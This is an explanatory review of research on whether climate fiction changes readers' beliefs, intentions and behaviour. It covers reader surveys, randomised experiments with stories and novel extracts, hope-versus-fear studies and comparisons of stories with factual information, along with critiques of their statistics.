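The setting mattered to many readers, though it did not always make the threat feel closer. A man from South Florida said that the flooding of Miami in *Ultimatum* hit close to home. A woman in Arkansas found the drought in *The Water Knife* plausible and felt anxious about the future, but thought she was in less danger because she lived in the mid-South. Readers can also connect with a place more readily than with the people in it. Lahtinen and Löytty describe a study of Finnish upper secondary students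 who read Emmi Itäranta's *Memory of Water*, a novel set in a parched northern Europe. The students were reluctant to identify with the protagonist, but many seemed to identify with the novel's drought-stricken world.

Readers reported mostly negative feelings. Schneider-Mayerson classified only 26% of the answers about feelings as even slightly positive, including mixed answers such as one from a reader who found a book both stressful and inspiring. The positive answers mostly came from people who liked a resilient character, such as Dellarobia in *Flight Behavior*, who leaves a bad marriage and decides to go to college. Readers of *The Collapse of Western Civilization* described themselves as helpless, angry and depressed. A manager in New York who had lived through Hurricane Sandy read *Odds Against Tomorrow*, in which a flood destroys parts of the city, and concluded that climate change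 was real but perhaps too big to solve.

Schneider-Mayerson argues that such feelings work against the authors' aims. Drawing on the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes, he writes that people who feel helpless about a threat tend to avoid the subject, and that anger can lead to action but guilt and sadness seldom do. His worry about efficacy beliefs is reasonable, since many of the Alarmed already lack them. But he infers the effect on action from the emotions readers named, and did not measure what they did next. At least one reader, a teacher in Louisiana, reacted in the opposite way. He said that the bleak future in *The Collapse of Western Civilization* had strengthened his resolve to save energy and to vote for politicians who took the climate crisis seriously.

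Sceptics were mostly unmoved. A conservative in Missouri who read Antti Tuomainen's *The Healer* with her book club thought it over the top, and said it had reinforced her low opinion of politicians who talk about climate change. A man in Vermont called *Forty Signs of Rain* a joke, because God had promised not to flood the Earth again. A municipal administrator in Pennsylvania enjoyed the story of *Flight Behavior*, but assumed that Kingsolver, whom she knew as a climate campaigner, had exaggerated the danger to the butterflies. Her reaction counts against the idea that enjoyment disarms criticism. The exceptions included a conservative in Washington who found *The Collapse of Western Civilization* so believable that he hated discussing it. Fewer than thirty of the 161 readers were conservative, so the survey provides little evidence of how common either reaction is.

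Some liberals also reported no effect, but for a different reason. A writer in Minnesota said *The Water Knife* had not influenced him at all because he already believed that much of what it described was possible.

Almost half of the readers (48.4%) had discussed the book with friends or family. Some had also changed their behavior, though often in ways that make little difference to the climate. Three readers became more worried, but none of them turned to politics. A teacher in Texas said that *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her priorities, and that her household started using recyclable shopping bags right after she read it. A young woman in Louisiana began to use less water after reading *The Water Knife*, and reported eating less meat and driving or flying less, but did not start voting on climate policy or join any protests. After reading *The Healer*, a research chemist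 in Illinois wondered what she could do now to survive in a world like the one in the book.

### Relying on readers' memories

Nobody had recorded these readers' views before they read the book, so a reader who said that it changed her was comparing her current opinion with one she remembered. The errors could go in either direction. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, which would hide a change. But someone who is paid to answer questions about a book's lesson may feel obliged to find one.

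The method also over-represents books that made an impression. People who had forgotten a novel's plot or given up on it early could not have described it, so they were unlikely to be in the sample. The nurse's memory of *Ultimatum* shows that images from a climate novel can last for years, which few experiments run long enough to test, but the survey cannot show how often this happens.

Schneider-Mayerson gives percentages for positive feelings and for conversations, but for most other responses he uses words like "many" and "some", so we can't tell whether the shopping bags were a typical result. The same problem affects his most hopeful conclusion, that climate fiction is nudging some Concerned readers towards the Alarmed group. His evidence consists of answers like one from a woman in Virginia who had cared about the environment for fifty years and said that *Flight Behavior* had heightened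 her worry. She may well be right about herself, but showing that readers had moved from one group to another would require asking them the four Six Americas questions before and after reading the book.

### Sympathy and fear among readers of *The Water Knife*

Schneider-Mayerson's second survey, in January 2018, was about a single novel, *The Water Knife*. It is set in a Southwest that has run short of water. The states have closed their borders, refugees from Texas crowd into Phoenix, and a hired enforcer named Angel Velasquez secures water for his bosses in Las Vegas. According to a summary by the research network Empirical Ecocriticism, the survey included 86 Americans who had read the novel and a control group of 183 regular fiction readers who had not.

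This control group was better than the 2016 comparison sample because everyone in it read fiction. Schneider-Mayerson also showed its members the novel's cover, a description and a blurb, and asked how likely they were to read it. He could then compare readers with people who found the book appealing but had not read it. This removes some of the self-selection but not all of it, since people who say they would read a novel may still differ from those who do.

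To find out whether the novel had made readers more aware of climate injustice, Schneider-Mayerson asked people who had read it and people who hadn't to picture those most affected by climate change and describe what they looked like. He then sorted the answers by whether they singled out groups who suffer more than others or treated everyone as equally vulnerable. In *An Interview with Author and Scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson*, he told the editor Amy Brady that the two groups differed significantly, which he took to mean that the novel raised awareness of injustice. That is plausible, but people who already cared about injustice may have been more likely to choose the book. Readers taking a survey about the novel may also have pictured its many refugees without having changed their minds about who suffers most.

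Two of the novel's three protagonists are climate migrants, and a wide range of readers identified with them. But the novel made other readers afraid of climate migrants. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson describes a self-described "very liberal" cashier in Erie, Pennsylvania. He said the novel had taught him to appreciate what he had, and that he wasted water every day without thinking of people who had none. He then imagined what those people would do to him to get his water for an hour, and wrote, "That thought frightens me."

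Other readers also drew lessons that Bacigalupi probably did not intend. Some were troubled by the inequality between the rich, who live safely in self-sufficient buildings, and the refugees suffering outside. Just as many felt grateful for their own comfortable lives. In the novel, trusting other people is dangerous and empathy can be fatal. Schneider-Mayerson told Brady that both conservatives and liberals found this picture of human nature convincing. Bacigalupi meant it as a warning about what would happen if people failed to act on climate change, but a reader who concludes that everyone is selfish has less reason to expect collective action to work.

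Schneider-Mayerson fears that such novels could build support for leaving poorer people to suffer, or even for ecofascism, an authoritarian politics that its supporters justify on environmental grounds. The survey shows that a reader can come away from *The Water Knife* frightened of migrants, but not how often this happens or whether the fear affects anyone's politics. Still, open questions are good at finding answers like the cashier's. If he had only been asked to rate his worry about climate change, he might have scored higher than before, and a researcher would have counted the novel as a success.

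*The Water Knife* also seemed to attract more conservatives and moderates than other climate fiction did. It is a violent thriller with a cliffhanger at the end of every chapter, which may explain its wider appeal. If so, the same features that attracted conservatives and moderates may also have made some of them fear the migrants.

In the same survey, Schneider-Mayerson asked people to rank possible responses to climate change from 1 (most effective) to 11 (least effective). The novel's readers put recycling first, with an average rank of 3.7. Driving less came second at 5.0, and voting based on a candidate's climate position came fourth at 5.7. Flying less (6.4), joining protests (6.9) and having a smaller family (7.4) came last. Schneider-Mayerson contrasts this with a 2017 study by Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas, who found that having fewer children, living without a car and avoiding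 flights cut a person's emissions far more than recycling does.

The control group's rankings were similar, so there is no sign that the novel caused or corrected the mistake. Schneider-Mayerson wants novelists to show readers what effective action looks like, and notes that four of the nineteen books in his first survey already describe possible political responses in detail. One of them is *The Healer*, which led the chemist in Illinois to think about her own survival.

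## Experiments with climate short stories and novel extracts

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that limits these surveys. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reported the first randomised experiment on climate fiction. Reading a climate short story had small but significant effects on several beliefs and attitudes about global warming, but the effects were no longer significant a month later.

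### The first randomised test

The experiment took place online. Weber (2024), in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, writes that the researchers recruited more than 2,000 people across the United States. All of them belonged to two of the Six Americas, the Concerned and the Cautious, and the environmental news site Grist reported that they were people with an interest in reading fiction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three short stories:

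- "In-Flight Entertainment" by Helen Simpson, a realist story set in the present. A businessman who doubts climate change discusses it with a climate scientist on a plane, while another passenger has a heart attack.
- "The Tamarisk Hunter" by Paolo Bacigalupi, the author of *The Water Knife*. It takes place in a future American Southwest ruined by drought.
- A story by David Foster Wallace with no environmental theme, which served as the control.

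Everyone then answered the same questions about climate change.

A climate story is probably most likely to show an effect on the Concerned and the Cautious, and the experiment can't show how a sceptic would respond to either story. Because members of these two neighbouring groups give fairly similar answers, choosing them also tends to produce a larger *d* for the same shift in worry.

According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading*, both climate stories made readers worry more about global warming, consider it more important, and expect it to do more harm to themselves and to future generations. The four Six Americas questions cover these same topics, so the stories moved readers toward the Alarmed group.

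The stories also strengthened the belief that global warming will cause more natural disasters and more poverty. Schneider-Mayerson also lists droughts and refugees. But expecting more refugees does not obviously lead readers towards climate action. The cashier who became frightened of people without water after reading *The Water Knife* would presumably also have expected there to be more such people.

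All of these outcomes are beliefs and feelings about a threat, rather than support for a policy, a plan to do something or an observed act. Schneider-Mayerson himself told Weber that "we sometimes fetishize raising awareness," adding that people are aware of many things that never affect how they act.

The effects were small according to the abstract, and Schneider-Mayerson has since described them as small to medium, which suggests values of *d* from about 0.2 to perhaps 0.5. Neither the abstract nor the researchers' summaries give a figure for any outcome, or report how many readers moved from one of the Six Americas to another or how many came back a month later. As a rough illustration of a small effect, if 30% of the control group were very worried and answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to about 37% among readers of a climate story.

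### What the comparison with the control story leaves open

Schneider-Mayerson was somewhat surprised that the two climate stories had similar effects. "The Tamarisk Hunter" depicts life during a drought, while the men in "In-Flight Entertainment" talk about climate change on a present-day flight. If climate stories worked mainly by helping readers picture the harm, "The Tamarisk Hunter" should have had a larger effect. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of *d* = 0.1 between the two, but there is no sign of a large one.

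Another explanation fits the result at least as well. Both climate stories kept readers' attention on climate change for about twenty pages, and people may rate a problem as more important when they have just been thinking about it. The Wallace story did not remind readers of climate change. A factual article might have had the same effect as the climate stories, but this experiment had no group that read one. Readers of the climate stories could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear, since the questions were about the subject of the story they had just read.

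The similar results make it less likely that the effect was a quirk of one text, but two stories are still a small sample. In the introduction to *Empirical Ecocriticism*, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues describe another experiment from the book, on Alice Walker's "Am I Blue?", which activists and scholars have praised as effective advocacy for animal rights. The researchers tried to replicate an earlier Polish study's findings in the United States, but the results only partly confirmed their hypotheses. They concluded that a radical text may fail with readers who do not already share its perspective.

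In a mediation analysis of the 2020 experiment, transportation (absorption in the story) mediated many of the effects, and identification mediated some. Empirical Ecocriticism therefore recommends that communicators try to maximise both. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not randomise how absorbed participants were.

A climate story's measured effect on absorption is also larger when the control story is dull, even though the control story wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the climate. The apparent importance of absorption may therefore depend partly on how much participants enjoyed the David Foster Wallace story used as the control.

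In *How climate change narratives help to engage audiences*, Bilandzic and Kalch report an experiment with 304 people on Maja Lunde's novel *History of Water*. They concluded that a story has to engage its readers to have any effect. The same doubt applies here, because they again treated engagement as a step between the story and its effects.

### One month later

A month later, the differences between readers of the climate stories and the control group had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. Schneider-Mayerson told Grist that nobody would expect a 20-page story to change their life forever.

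An effect that is no longer significant at follow-up may still exist. It can lose significance because it has shrunk, because fewer people answered the second time, or both, and almost all follow-ups lose some participants. The hypothetical numbers below, which are not the experiment's results, show what could happen if half the participants came back and the measured effect had halved.

| | People in each group | Measured *d* | 95% interval |
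|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | 550 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| One month later | 275 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For small effects and two groups of *n* people, it is approximately:

*d* ± 1.96 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

The effect is significant straight after reading, when the confidence interval lies entirely above zero, but not a month later, when the interval includes zero. The later interval also includes 0.20, the effect measured at the start, so data like these would be compatible with an effect that had vanished, halved, or not faded at all.

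A follow-up of this size would also often miss a real effect. With 275 people in each group, it would miss the effect about one time in three if the true size had stayed at 0.20, and nearly four times in five if it had fallen to 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to return. To find out whether an effect has faded, they should test the change between the two measurements rather than test each one separately against zero.

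None of this is evidence that the effect lasted. The estimates did get smaller, as they would if the effect were fading. A follow-up can also overstate how long an effect lasts if people who disliked a climate story are less willing to answer a second questionnaire, because those who return will then include too many of the people it impressed.

The researchers measured the effect immediately and after a month, so it could have disappeared by the next morning or declined gradually over several weeks. Their results therefore don't support the business news site TriplePundit's claim that the impact of climate fiction "only lasts about a month". Experiments with stories about animal welfare give some idea of what happens in between. Bilandzic and Kalch, in *Fictional Narratives for Environmental Sustainability Communication*, review research by the literary scholar Wojciech Malecki and others,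 in which people who read such a story still had more positive attitudes to animals a week later. The effect did not last in the long term, and the researchers saw no change in behaviour.

Schneider-Mayerson believes the immediate effect is probably a lower limit on what climate fiction does, because people outside an experiment tend to read whole novels and to encounter the subject repeatedly elsewhere. A novel may well have a larger effect than a short story, but the experiment didn't test any novels. The conditions were also more favourable to the stories than ordinary reading is, because the participants came from the two groups most likely to respond, had a questionnaire waiting when they finished, and answered it while the story was fresh. A novel's influence on the people who buy it could therefore be larger or smaller than the experiment found.

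### Should a climate story frighten people or give them hope?

Schneider-Mayerson and his co-authors revised their paper as a chapter of *Empirical Ecocriticism*. According to the book's introduction, which he also co-wrote, they argue in the chapter that environmental media should not only describe threats but also promote self-efficacy, the sense that one can take action, and response efficacy, the sense that the action will work. This advice is one position in a long dispute over whether climate stories should frighten people or give them hope.

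Advocates of hopeful climate fiction often point to readers who say that frightening stories put them off. In *Environmental storytelling can help spread big ideas for saving the planet*, Baden (2018) describes giving 91 volunteers two bleak stories and two positive ones. One bleak story was about a woman caught in a flood, and the other was set at the end of the world. In one positive story, a terrorist plants a "flower bomb" that fills a bare patch of ground with flowers, and in the other, a boy who has watched *Blue Planet* starts collecting plastic to keep it out of the sea. The bleak stories motivated a few readers, but most found them discouraging, and one said, "It made me angry and I switched off." Baden saw no such avoidance in response to the positive stories, and one reader wanted to flower-bomb some land.

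These reactions don't show that hope works better than fear. Baden asked people how the stories had made them feel and what behaviour they had inspired, and she mentions no control group in her account. Everyone read both kinds of story, so they could easily notice the contrast. Baden is also not a neutral party, because her university runs a competition for stories about green solutions.

In both positive stories, a character does something readers could copy, while the flood and the end of the world in the other stories offer no such example. Readers may have responded to the example rather than to the cheerful tone. However, the actions shown, planting flowers and picking up plastic, do very little about greenhouse gases, like the recyclable shopping bags in Schneider-Mayerson's first survey.

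Others worry that hopeful messages make the audience complacent. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, review earlier research on climate messages, most of it not about fiction, and find mixed results. In one study, pessimistic messages led to stronger intentions to act than optimistic ones. In another, neither threatening nor hopeful messages had much effect. A third identified both fear and hope as motives for supporting climate policy. Troy and colleagues conclude that it would be "a gross oversimplification" to call either emotion good or bad in every case.

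### The Extended Parallel Process Model

The Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is one theory of how a frightening message could spur some people to act and paralyse others. According to the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.

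If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and considers whether they can do anything about it and whether acting would work. The revised chapter recommends promoting both the belief that one can act (self-efficacy) and the belief that the action would work (response efficacy). Someone who holds both beliefs tries to control the danger, for example by preparing for a flood or voting for a candidate who promises to cut emissions. Someone who lacks either belief tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the message is manipulative.

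Some readers' answers in Schneider-Mayerson's 2016 survey resemble these two reactions. The manager in New York who decided that climate change was perhaps too big to solve held a belief that should lead to fear control. The teacher in Louisiana who became more determined to act after reading a bleak book was trying to control the danger.

If the model is correct, making a climate novel more frightening will help only if readers can also see an effective response. Otherwise it may do harm. This matters particularly for the Alarmed, many of whom do not believe they can respond effectively.

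### Mixing hope and fear

The largest climate fiction experiment described here drew on this model. *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction* (Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, 2024) recruited 2,268 people in India and the United States. It compared dystopian climate fiction, which appeals to fear, with utopian climate fiction, which appeals to hope, and a mixture called "ambitopian". According to Mongabay India, the study used Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), which depicts a world in severe climate trouble but still offers hope.

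In *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*, a conference abstract for the project, Malecki predicted that dystopian and utopian fiction would each make Alarmed and Concerned readers less willing to act than a control group, and that only a combination of the two would make them more willing. The published paper has a milder hypothesis, that the combination would raise intentions to act more than either kind alone.

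The mixed text succeeded in making both Indian and American readers feel hope and fear together. Among the Americans, however, the dystopian text raised intentions more than the mixed text did.

The result counts against the popular advice to add hope to a frightening story. It counts less clearly against the Extended Parallel Process Model, because hope differs from efficacy. A reader can feel hopeful because someone else is handling the problem, yet see nothing to do herself. Readers who admire the international agency in Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* may not conclude that their own actions matter. Hopeful passages that followed the model closely would have to convince readers that they could take a particular action and that it would work.

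The result also compares the three texts with one another. The abstract does not report how much the dystopian text affected American readers relative to a control group, so its effect may have been small, though larger than those of the other two texts.

In India, the mixed text had an indirect effect on intentions through hope and fear, meaning that it made readers more hopeful and more afraid, and that readers who felt more of these emotions had stronger intentions. As with absorption, the researchers randomised the text but not the emotions. People who care a lot about the climate may feel more hope and fear, and intend to do more, whatever they have just read.

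This indirect result has received more attention than the failed prediction. Mongabay India's summary of the research said that ambitopian fiction "may be most effective in inspiring action". Jagadish Thaker, one of the researchers, told the site that frightening stories are good for attention but not for action, and that people also need to feel they can do something. That need is plausible, but the American readers' answers do not support the claim that frightening stories don't encourage action, at least when action is measured by what people say they intend to do.

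### Three versions of 2040

Troy and colleagues found a similar ordering in an experiment with 382 Americans. Their texts were mock blog posts rather than fiction, adapted from Eric Holthaus's book *The Future Earth*. One described a dark 2040 in which people had failed to deal with climate change, another described a bright 2040 in which they had succeeded, and a third included both. A control group read about hand-washing. The table shows average scores on scales from 1 to 7, adjusted for political ideology.

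| Blog post | Fear | Hope | Counter-arguing | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Both futures | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Hand-washing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

Intentions were highest after the dark post, but the differences among the four groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). If the posts had no effect, differences at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, and the usual cutoff is 5%. People who read about both futures were almost as frightened as those who read only about the dark one, but their intentions were about the same as those of people who read about hand-washing.

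The bright post did not make readers significantly more hopeful than the hand-washing post did, except among people who already had more faith than average in collective action. It also made readers argue back more. It had no measurable effect on readers' ability to imagine a better future, which Manda Scott hopes novels like hers will improve. A 245-word blog post is a poor substitute for a novel, though. It has room to mention that burning fossil fuels has become illegal, but not to show how that happened or what an ordinary week is like afterwards.

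Before participants read anything, Troy and colleagues asked how strongly they believed that people acting together could fight climate change. Their answers allowed a partial test of the idea that fear works only alongside efficacy. In a mediation analysis, the dark post raised intentions through fear by 0.90 points among people whose belief was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.25 points among people whose belief was one standard deviation below. In the second group, the dark post also lowered intentions by 0.12 points by provoking counter-arguments.

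The pattern partly fits Witte's model. The estimated gain through fear was larger among people who believed that action was possible, and the doubters argued back, which could be a form of fear control. But even among the doubters, the gain through fear was larger than the loss through counter-arguing, so the dark post does not seem to have paralysed them. Also, in Witte's model efficacy determines how people respond to fear, whereas in this analysis people with more faith in collective action were more frightened in the first place. As is usual in this research, the study did not randomise fear.

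### Children and *The Last Bear*

In a Dutch classroom experiment, *Hope or fear?*, Koolen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2026) had 142 children listen to hopeful or fearful passages from Hannah Gold's *The Last Bear*, a children's novel about a girl who befriends a polar bear. The passages did not affect the children's attitudes to climate change, but the children's intention to do something about it fell slightly, whichever passages they had heard.

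This fall in intentions is hard to interpret because the abstract mentions no control group of children who listened to something unrelated. Without one, the fall may have had little to do with the book. Children who have just said they will do a lot for the environment may give a more modest answer when an adult asks them again.

The comparison between hope and fear does not have this problem, since both groups went through the same routine, but it could have missed a modest advantage for hopeful or fearful passages. If the two groups were of equal size, each had 71 children, and the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

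The children reported a variety of emotions after listening, and Koolen and colleagues ask whether hope and fear can be studied as separate emotions. The question also applies to experiments with adults. A hopeful story usually has to frighten its readers a little first, because a rescue is hopeful only if somebody was in danger. Troy and colleagues' readers felt some hope even after the dark post. A researcher who compares a "hope" text with a "fear" text may find little difference between them because each evokes a mixture of both emotions.

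### Separating mood from efficacy

Novelists would benefit most from knowing whether a story's mood matters once readers can see something effective to do. These experiments can't show this, because their hopeful and frightening texts differed in too many other ways. A better test would use four versions of one story about a town threatened by a flood. The town would be destroyed in two versions and survive in the other two. In one version of each pair, residents would campaign for flood defences, which would save lives in the destroyed town or save the whole town where it survives. In the other, residents would do nothing and the outcome would depend on luck.

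If the Extended Parallel Process Model is right, the frightening version should raise intentions much more when the campaign makes a difference than when everything depends on luck. If hope drives the effect, readers should respond better whenever the town survives, even by luck. The test would also need a control group that reads an unrelated story, because otherwise a version that did less harm than the others could look like a success.

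Some evidence suggests that climate stories can influence readers without depicting a disaster. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* reports a London School of Economics experiment in which short stories about ordinary people deliberately helping the environment, at work or over lunch, strengthened readers' support for climate policy and their intentions to act.

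## Fiction against factual information, and effects on behaviour

Anandita Sabherwal and Ganga Shreedhar's London School of Economics experiment also tested whether readers would act. Participants could donate part of their payment to an environmental charity. The story that had strengthened people's intentions did not lead them to donate more.

Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap, and it is wide for climate change. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) cites a survey in which 28% of registered American voters said they would be willing to contact government officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year.

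Like the first experiment on climate short stories, theirs had no group that read plain facts, which might have worked just as well.

### Higher intentions, unchanged donations

In *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions*, 903 British adults each read one of four stories about a day in the life of a man called George. In three, George orders a vegan lunch with friends and signs a climate petition at work. He does so to protect the environment in one, to win other people's approval in another, and for his health in the third. In the fourth, the control, he does nothing for the climate.

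Only the first version made a reliable difference. The table compares it with the control. The first three outcomes are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Control story | George protects the environment | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for ten climate policies | 4.22 | 4.53 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act with others, such as signing a petition | 3.38 | 3.76 | 0.24 |
| Intention to act alone, such as hosting a meatless picnic | 3.33 | 3.67 | 0.20 |
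| Donation out of £1 | £0.46 | £0.48 | about 0.05 |

Sabherwal and Shreedhar attribute part of the effect on intentions to readers' identification with George. But readers identified almost as strongly with George in the version where he was looking after his health (4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45), and that version had no significant effect on any outcome. George's motive seems to have mattered more than how strongly readers identified with him.

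The donation involved real money. The researchers chose one participant in ten at random, multiplied that person's pound by ten, and split the resulting £10 between the participant and the charity as the participant had asked. Promising the whole pound therefore cost a participant £1 on average.

Sabherwal and Shreedhar suggest that the story may have changed behaviour closer to its plot, such as what people ate, but they did not measure this. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect on donations. With about 225 people in each group, the 95% interval for that effect runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.24, so donations may have risen by as much as individual intentions did (0.20).

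### The same story against a page of facts

Two years later Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024), in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, tested George against factual information. They recruited 1,085 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each person to one of five groups:

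- an unrelated story about George's day, as the control
- the story in which George acts to protect the environment, as text
- the same story as an audio recording
- the same story as an animation of five and a half minutes
- a text adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science

The climate story and the IPCC text were both 800 to 900 words long and covered the same themes, diet and energy. The IPCC text explained that shifting towards lower-emission foods could cut emissions. In the story, George is deciding what to have for lunch when he remembers reading about the emissions from red meat.

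The facts did better than the fiction. The last column of the table compares the facts with the written climate story. All averages are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Unrelated story | Climate story (text) | Facts (text) | Facts against climate story (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy support | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.78 | 0.21 |
| Individual intentions | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.85 | 0.20 |
| Sadness | 2.41 | 2.26 | 4.22 | 1.29 |
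| Guilt | 1.95 | 2.14 | 3.61 | 1.03 |

The three texts did not differ significantly in their effects on donations or on intentions to act with others.

The written story had no effect on policy support, although an almost identical story had raised it by 0.27 in the earlier experiment. This failure to replicate matters more than the donation finding, which Shreedhar and colleagues point out they did replicate. Both experiments recruited British participants from the same website and asked them about the same ten policies. Pooling the two results gives an effect of about 0.14, which is probably a better estimate than either result alone.

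Shreedhar and colleagues note that the IPCC text described policy solutions, while George's story was about one man's choices. One possible reason the facts worked better is that people who had just read about changing the energy system were readier to support policies that would change it. The facts also made readers far sadder and guiltier, whereas George's cheerful day gave them little to feel guilty about. In *Eliciting empathy and anticipated guilt to promote pro-environmental actions* (2026), an experiment with stories about animals harmed by climate change, people who expected to feel guiltier also had stronger intentions to act, though this is only an association.

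Readers rated the story no more absorbing than the IPCC text, although the usual argument for stories is that they absorb people more than information does. Two behavioural scientists wrote the story to fit a research question, and a novelist might have done better. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the short, purpose-written stories a campaign might commission, but not of literary fiction.

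### The animated version

The animation was the only version of the story that raised donations. People who watched it promised an average of 47p of their pound, compared with 39p in the control group (*d* = 0.24). They also felt happier, more hopeful and more inspired. But they were no more supportive of climate policy than the control group, and no more likely to say they would act. In 2022 the story had the reverse effect, raising intentions but not donations, so researchers evidently can't use either measure as a substitute for the other.

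The evidence for the donation effect is not strong. Shreedhar and colleagues found no significant overall difference in donations among the control group and the three versions of the story (*p* = 0.09), and the animation did not do significantly better than the written story. Promising the full pound also cost a participant only about 9p on average, compared with £1 in the earlier experiment, because the researchers picked just five people and multiplied their donations by 20.

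Even if the effect is real, the story's climate content may explain little of it. The control group read a text, while the animation group both saw George help the environment and watched a cartoon with music. Shreedhar and colleagues cite research showing that happier people give more, so a pleasant animation of George's other, climate-free day might have raised donations too. They did not animate the IPCC text either, so nobody knows whether pictures and a soundtrack would have increased the effect of the facts as much.

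The animation helped people imagine a different future, such as a world without fossil fuels, more than the text (*d* = 0.30) or the recording did. Its advantage over the unrelated story was not statistically significant.

### Two earlier comparisons of stories with information

Two earlier studies had compared climate stories with factual information, and researchers often cite them as evidence for opposite conclusions. *Stories vs. facts* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) concluded that stories are consistently better at getting people to act, but the evidence from its three studies is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

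In the first study, 158 people in a laboratory at a Danish university read a story about reducing waste, an informational text with the same content, or a neutral article about the construction of a university. The researchers then observed their behaviour. Compared with readers of the informational text, readers of the story had about twice the odds of recycling and of subscribing to a Greenpeace newsletter. They were also more likely to answer an unpaid survey six weeks later, though that reflects goodwill towards the researchers at least as much as concern for the environment.

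With about fifty people in each group, a doubling of the odds is too small to be statistically significant. The story group donated more of its payment than the information group (*d* = 0.21), but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.59, so the story could instead have led to smaller donations than the information did.

For the other two studies, Morris and colleagues used real videos by organisations such as NASA and the World Bank. Some told a story, with a character, a goal and a setting, while others mainly presented information. These studies compared ways of presenting climate change, rather than fiction with fact. In an online study of 315 Americans, the story videos were more absorbing (*d* = 0.64), but their viewers did not volunteer more time to help with climate research.

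In the last study, 81 people watched six videos while sensors recorded their heartbeat and sweating. After each video, they could donate some of a dollar in earnings. Stories did not raise donations directly, and how absorbed people felt did not predict how much they gave. Morris and colleagues argue for an indirect effect in which stories with sad endings slowed people's hearts, and people with slower hearts gave more. The stories did slow viewers' hearts, but the intervals for the link between heart rate and donations, and for the role of the ending, both include zero.

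Wong-Parodi and Feygina (2021), in *Engaging people on climate change*, gave Americans texts about warming at the North Pole. According to Shreedhar and colleagues' summary, some of the 438 participants read emotional stories about harm to polar animals or to Santa Claus and his reindeer. They did not feel more emotion than readers of a scientific text, and were no more likely to donate or sign up for emails. Their intentions to help limit climate change even seemed lower.

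Wong-Parodi and Feygina draw a more hopeful conclusion from another part of their results. People who felt strong emotions, whether positive or negative, were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act, and the pattern for negative emotions was especially strong among conservatives. The researchers write that emotion increased concern, but they randomised the texts, not the emotions, so the emotions may not have caused the concern.

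These studies do not show that fiction is more effective than factual information, and in the largest direct comparison of the two in written form, the factual text had the larger effect. The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Morris and colleagues' donation results are too imprecise to contradict the others.

### A march in memory of a dog

In 2022, the economists Page, Ruebeck and Walsh asked 445 young Americans why they had not contacted Congress about climate change in the past year. The most common reason, which 38% ranked among their top two, was that doing so would make no difference. The economists therefore wrote a story meant to change an efficacy belief, the belief that government responds when citizens demand something.

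Their experiment ran from November 2022 to February 2023, shortly after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. They recruited people who accepted that climate change is mostly human-caused but did not know that the government had just made substantial progress on it. Of the 5,879 people in the final sample, 59% were Democrats and 9% were Republicans, and 85% rated their worry about climate change at least 5 out of 7. Only 18% agreed even somewhat that the government responds when citizens push for policy on issues like climate change.

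Everyone first watched a short video about global warming and emissions targets. Page and colleagues then randomly divided them into three groups of about 2,000:

- a control group, which saw more about the targets but nothing about the new law
- an information group, which learned that the law would achieve about 65% of the remaining cuts the United States needed to meet its 2030 target
- a story group, which saw the same information about the law and then a five-minute animated story

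In the story, a young woman, Annie, loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. She is angry and has given up on the government, until she meets an elderly man organising a climate march. He tells her that citizens won earlier struggles, such as votes for women, by acting together. Annie recruits marchers, thousands of people turn out for Gilbert, and her television interview reaches the whole country. The march becomes part of a movement that finally forces the government to pass a climate bill. The film cost about $11,000 to make.

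Learning about the law raised belief in the government's responsiveness by only 0.07 standard deviations, while the story added another 0.51. The information made people more hopeful and raised their average estimate of the chance that the United States would meet its 2030 target by 5.7 percentage points, from 28.7%. But it had no detectable effect on donations or other climate action. People who learned about the law also wanted slightly less additional climate policy than the control group did (by 0.11 standard deviations), perhaps because the problem seemed to be under control.

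The next table shows what people did at the end of the survey. The second column gives the control group's average, and the third gives what the story added to the effect of the information.

| Action | Control group | Added by the story |
|---|---|---|
| Promised part of a possible $80 prize to a climate lobbying group | 51% | 5 percentage points |
| Average amount promised | $14.94 | $2.88 (19%) |
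| Clicked on a map of climate marches | 7.9% | 4.3 percentage points (54%) |
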